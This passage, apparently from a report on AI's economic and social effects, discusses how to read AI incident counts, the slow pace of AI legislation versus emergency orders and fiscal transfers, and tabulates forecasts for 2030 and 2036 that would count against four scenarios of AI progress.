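Counts of AI incidents are an imperfect measure of turbulence in public life. Public databases rely heavily on news reports, so their totals rise when journalists pay more attention, and also when people use AI more. If incidents doubled in a year when AI use tripled, each use would have become a third less likely to cause one. The total is the better measure of disruption, but the number of incidents per use is a better measure of safety. Because a single disaster matters more than many embarrassing chatbot errors, both measures would be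 more useful if they covered only serious cases, such as those that cause deaths or very large losses.

Legislation is slow compared with AI. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, over three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. At its earlier rate of doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon would grow about 50-fold in that time. At the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 1,900-fold.

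Governments can move much faster when they use emergency powers. The American order that led Anthropic to disable two models took effect within hours. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, Congress approved over $2 trillion in pandemic relief, about a tenth of a year's output. Korinek and colleagues estimate that transfers of about 9% of output could make up cognitive workers' losses in the extreme scenario, so transfers on the scale needed are not impossible. But the payments would have to continue each year, and the researchers note that no government has ever made transfers this large in response to a new technology.

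Fast emergency action can itself cause turbulence, because firms can't plan around an order that arrives overnight. A growing share of AI policy made by sudden order would suggest that institutions were struggling to keep up. Rules that lasted for years without major changes would be a sign of calm. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) takes a useful step towards planning ahead by working out how different combinations of growth, inequality and job loss would affect the federal debt.

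### Results that would count against each view

The predictions below are rough and again assume no deliberate slowdown. Those for the ceiling view also assume that AI does most of its own research by about 2030. A recession, war or pandemic could distort almost any of these measures, so agreement among several would be much stronger evidence than a single result.

| Measure and latest reading | Input slowdown | Ceiling | Continuing acceleration | Slow spread | What would count against a view |
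|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of work tasks that involve AI:** about 1.4% | 2030: 5–12%<br>2036: growing more slowly | 2030: 12–30%<br>2036: most cognitive work | 2030: 12–30%<br>2036: much physical work too | 2030: about 4%<br>2036: about 10% | 30% in 2030: slow spread<br>Under 10% in 2036: ceiling |
| **Growth in US output per hour:** about 2.8% a year | 2030: 2–4%<br>2036: 2–3% | 2030: above 5%<br>2036: very high, or falling from a peak | 2030: 3–5%<br>2036: above 5% and rising | 2030: 2–3%<br>2036: 2–3% | Above 5% in 2030: slow spread<br>Never above 3% by 2036: ceiling<br>A lasting fall from a peak: continuing acceleration |
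| **US unemployment:** 4.0%, with a shrinking labour force | 2030: 4–6%<br>2036: near 4% | 2030: rising<br>2036: high, perhaps falling | 2030: rising<br>2036: high or unstable | 2030: 4–5%<br>2036: 4–5% | Above 10% without a financial crisis: slow spread |
| **Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs:** 19% | 2030: wider<br>2036: stable | 2030: spreading to older workers<br>2036: levelling off | 2030: spreading to older workers<br>2036: spreading to manual jobs | 2030: slightly wider<br>2036: still mostly among the young | A similar gap for experienced workers by 2030: slow spread<br>No gap by 2030: ceiling |
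| **Occupational churn:** no clear break since ChatGPT | 2030: higher<br>2036: falling | 2030: high<br>2036: still high | 2030: high<br>2036: higher | 2030: slightly higher<br>2036: about the same | Above the 1940–1970 level by 2036: slow spread<br>Still rising in 2036: input slowdown |
| **AI investment by large cloud companies:** about $800 billion a year | 2030: flat or falling<br>2036: slow growth | 2030: several trillion dollars<br>2036: levelling off | 2030: several trillion dollars<br>2036: rising, with more spent on robots | 2030: moderate growth, perhaps after a crash<br>2036: moderate growth | Doubling every year to 2030: input slowdown<br>A fall in 2028 alone: none of them |
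| **Real long-term interest rates:** hard to separate from high inflation | 2030: near normal<br>2036: near normal | 2030: high for the next few years, lower after that<br>2036: falling | 2030: high, and higher for later years<br>2036: higher still | 2030: near normal<br>2036: near normal | Weak evidence against any view, because investors may be wrong |
| **Speed of AI law:** years for a major law, hours for an emergency order | 2030: behind<br>2036: catching up | 2030: far behind<br>2036: starting to catch up | 2030: far behind<br>2036: further behind | 2030: slightly behind<br>2036: keeping pace | Stable, lasting rules by 2036: continuing acceleration<br>Frequent emergency orders in 2036: input slowdown |
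| **Serious AI incidents:** counts depend on press coverage | 2030: more<br>2036: fewer for each use | 2030: many more<br>2036: past the peak | 2030: many more<br>2036: more, and of new kinds | 2030: slightly more<br>2036: rising with use | A lasting fall before 2036: continuing acceleration |
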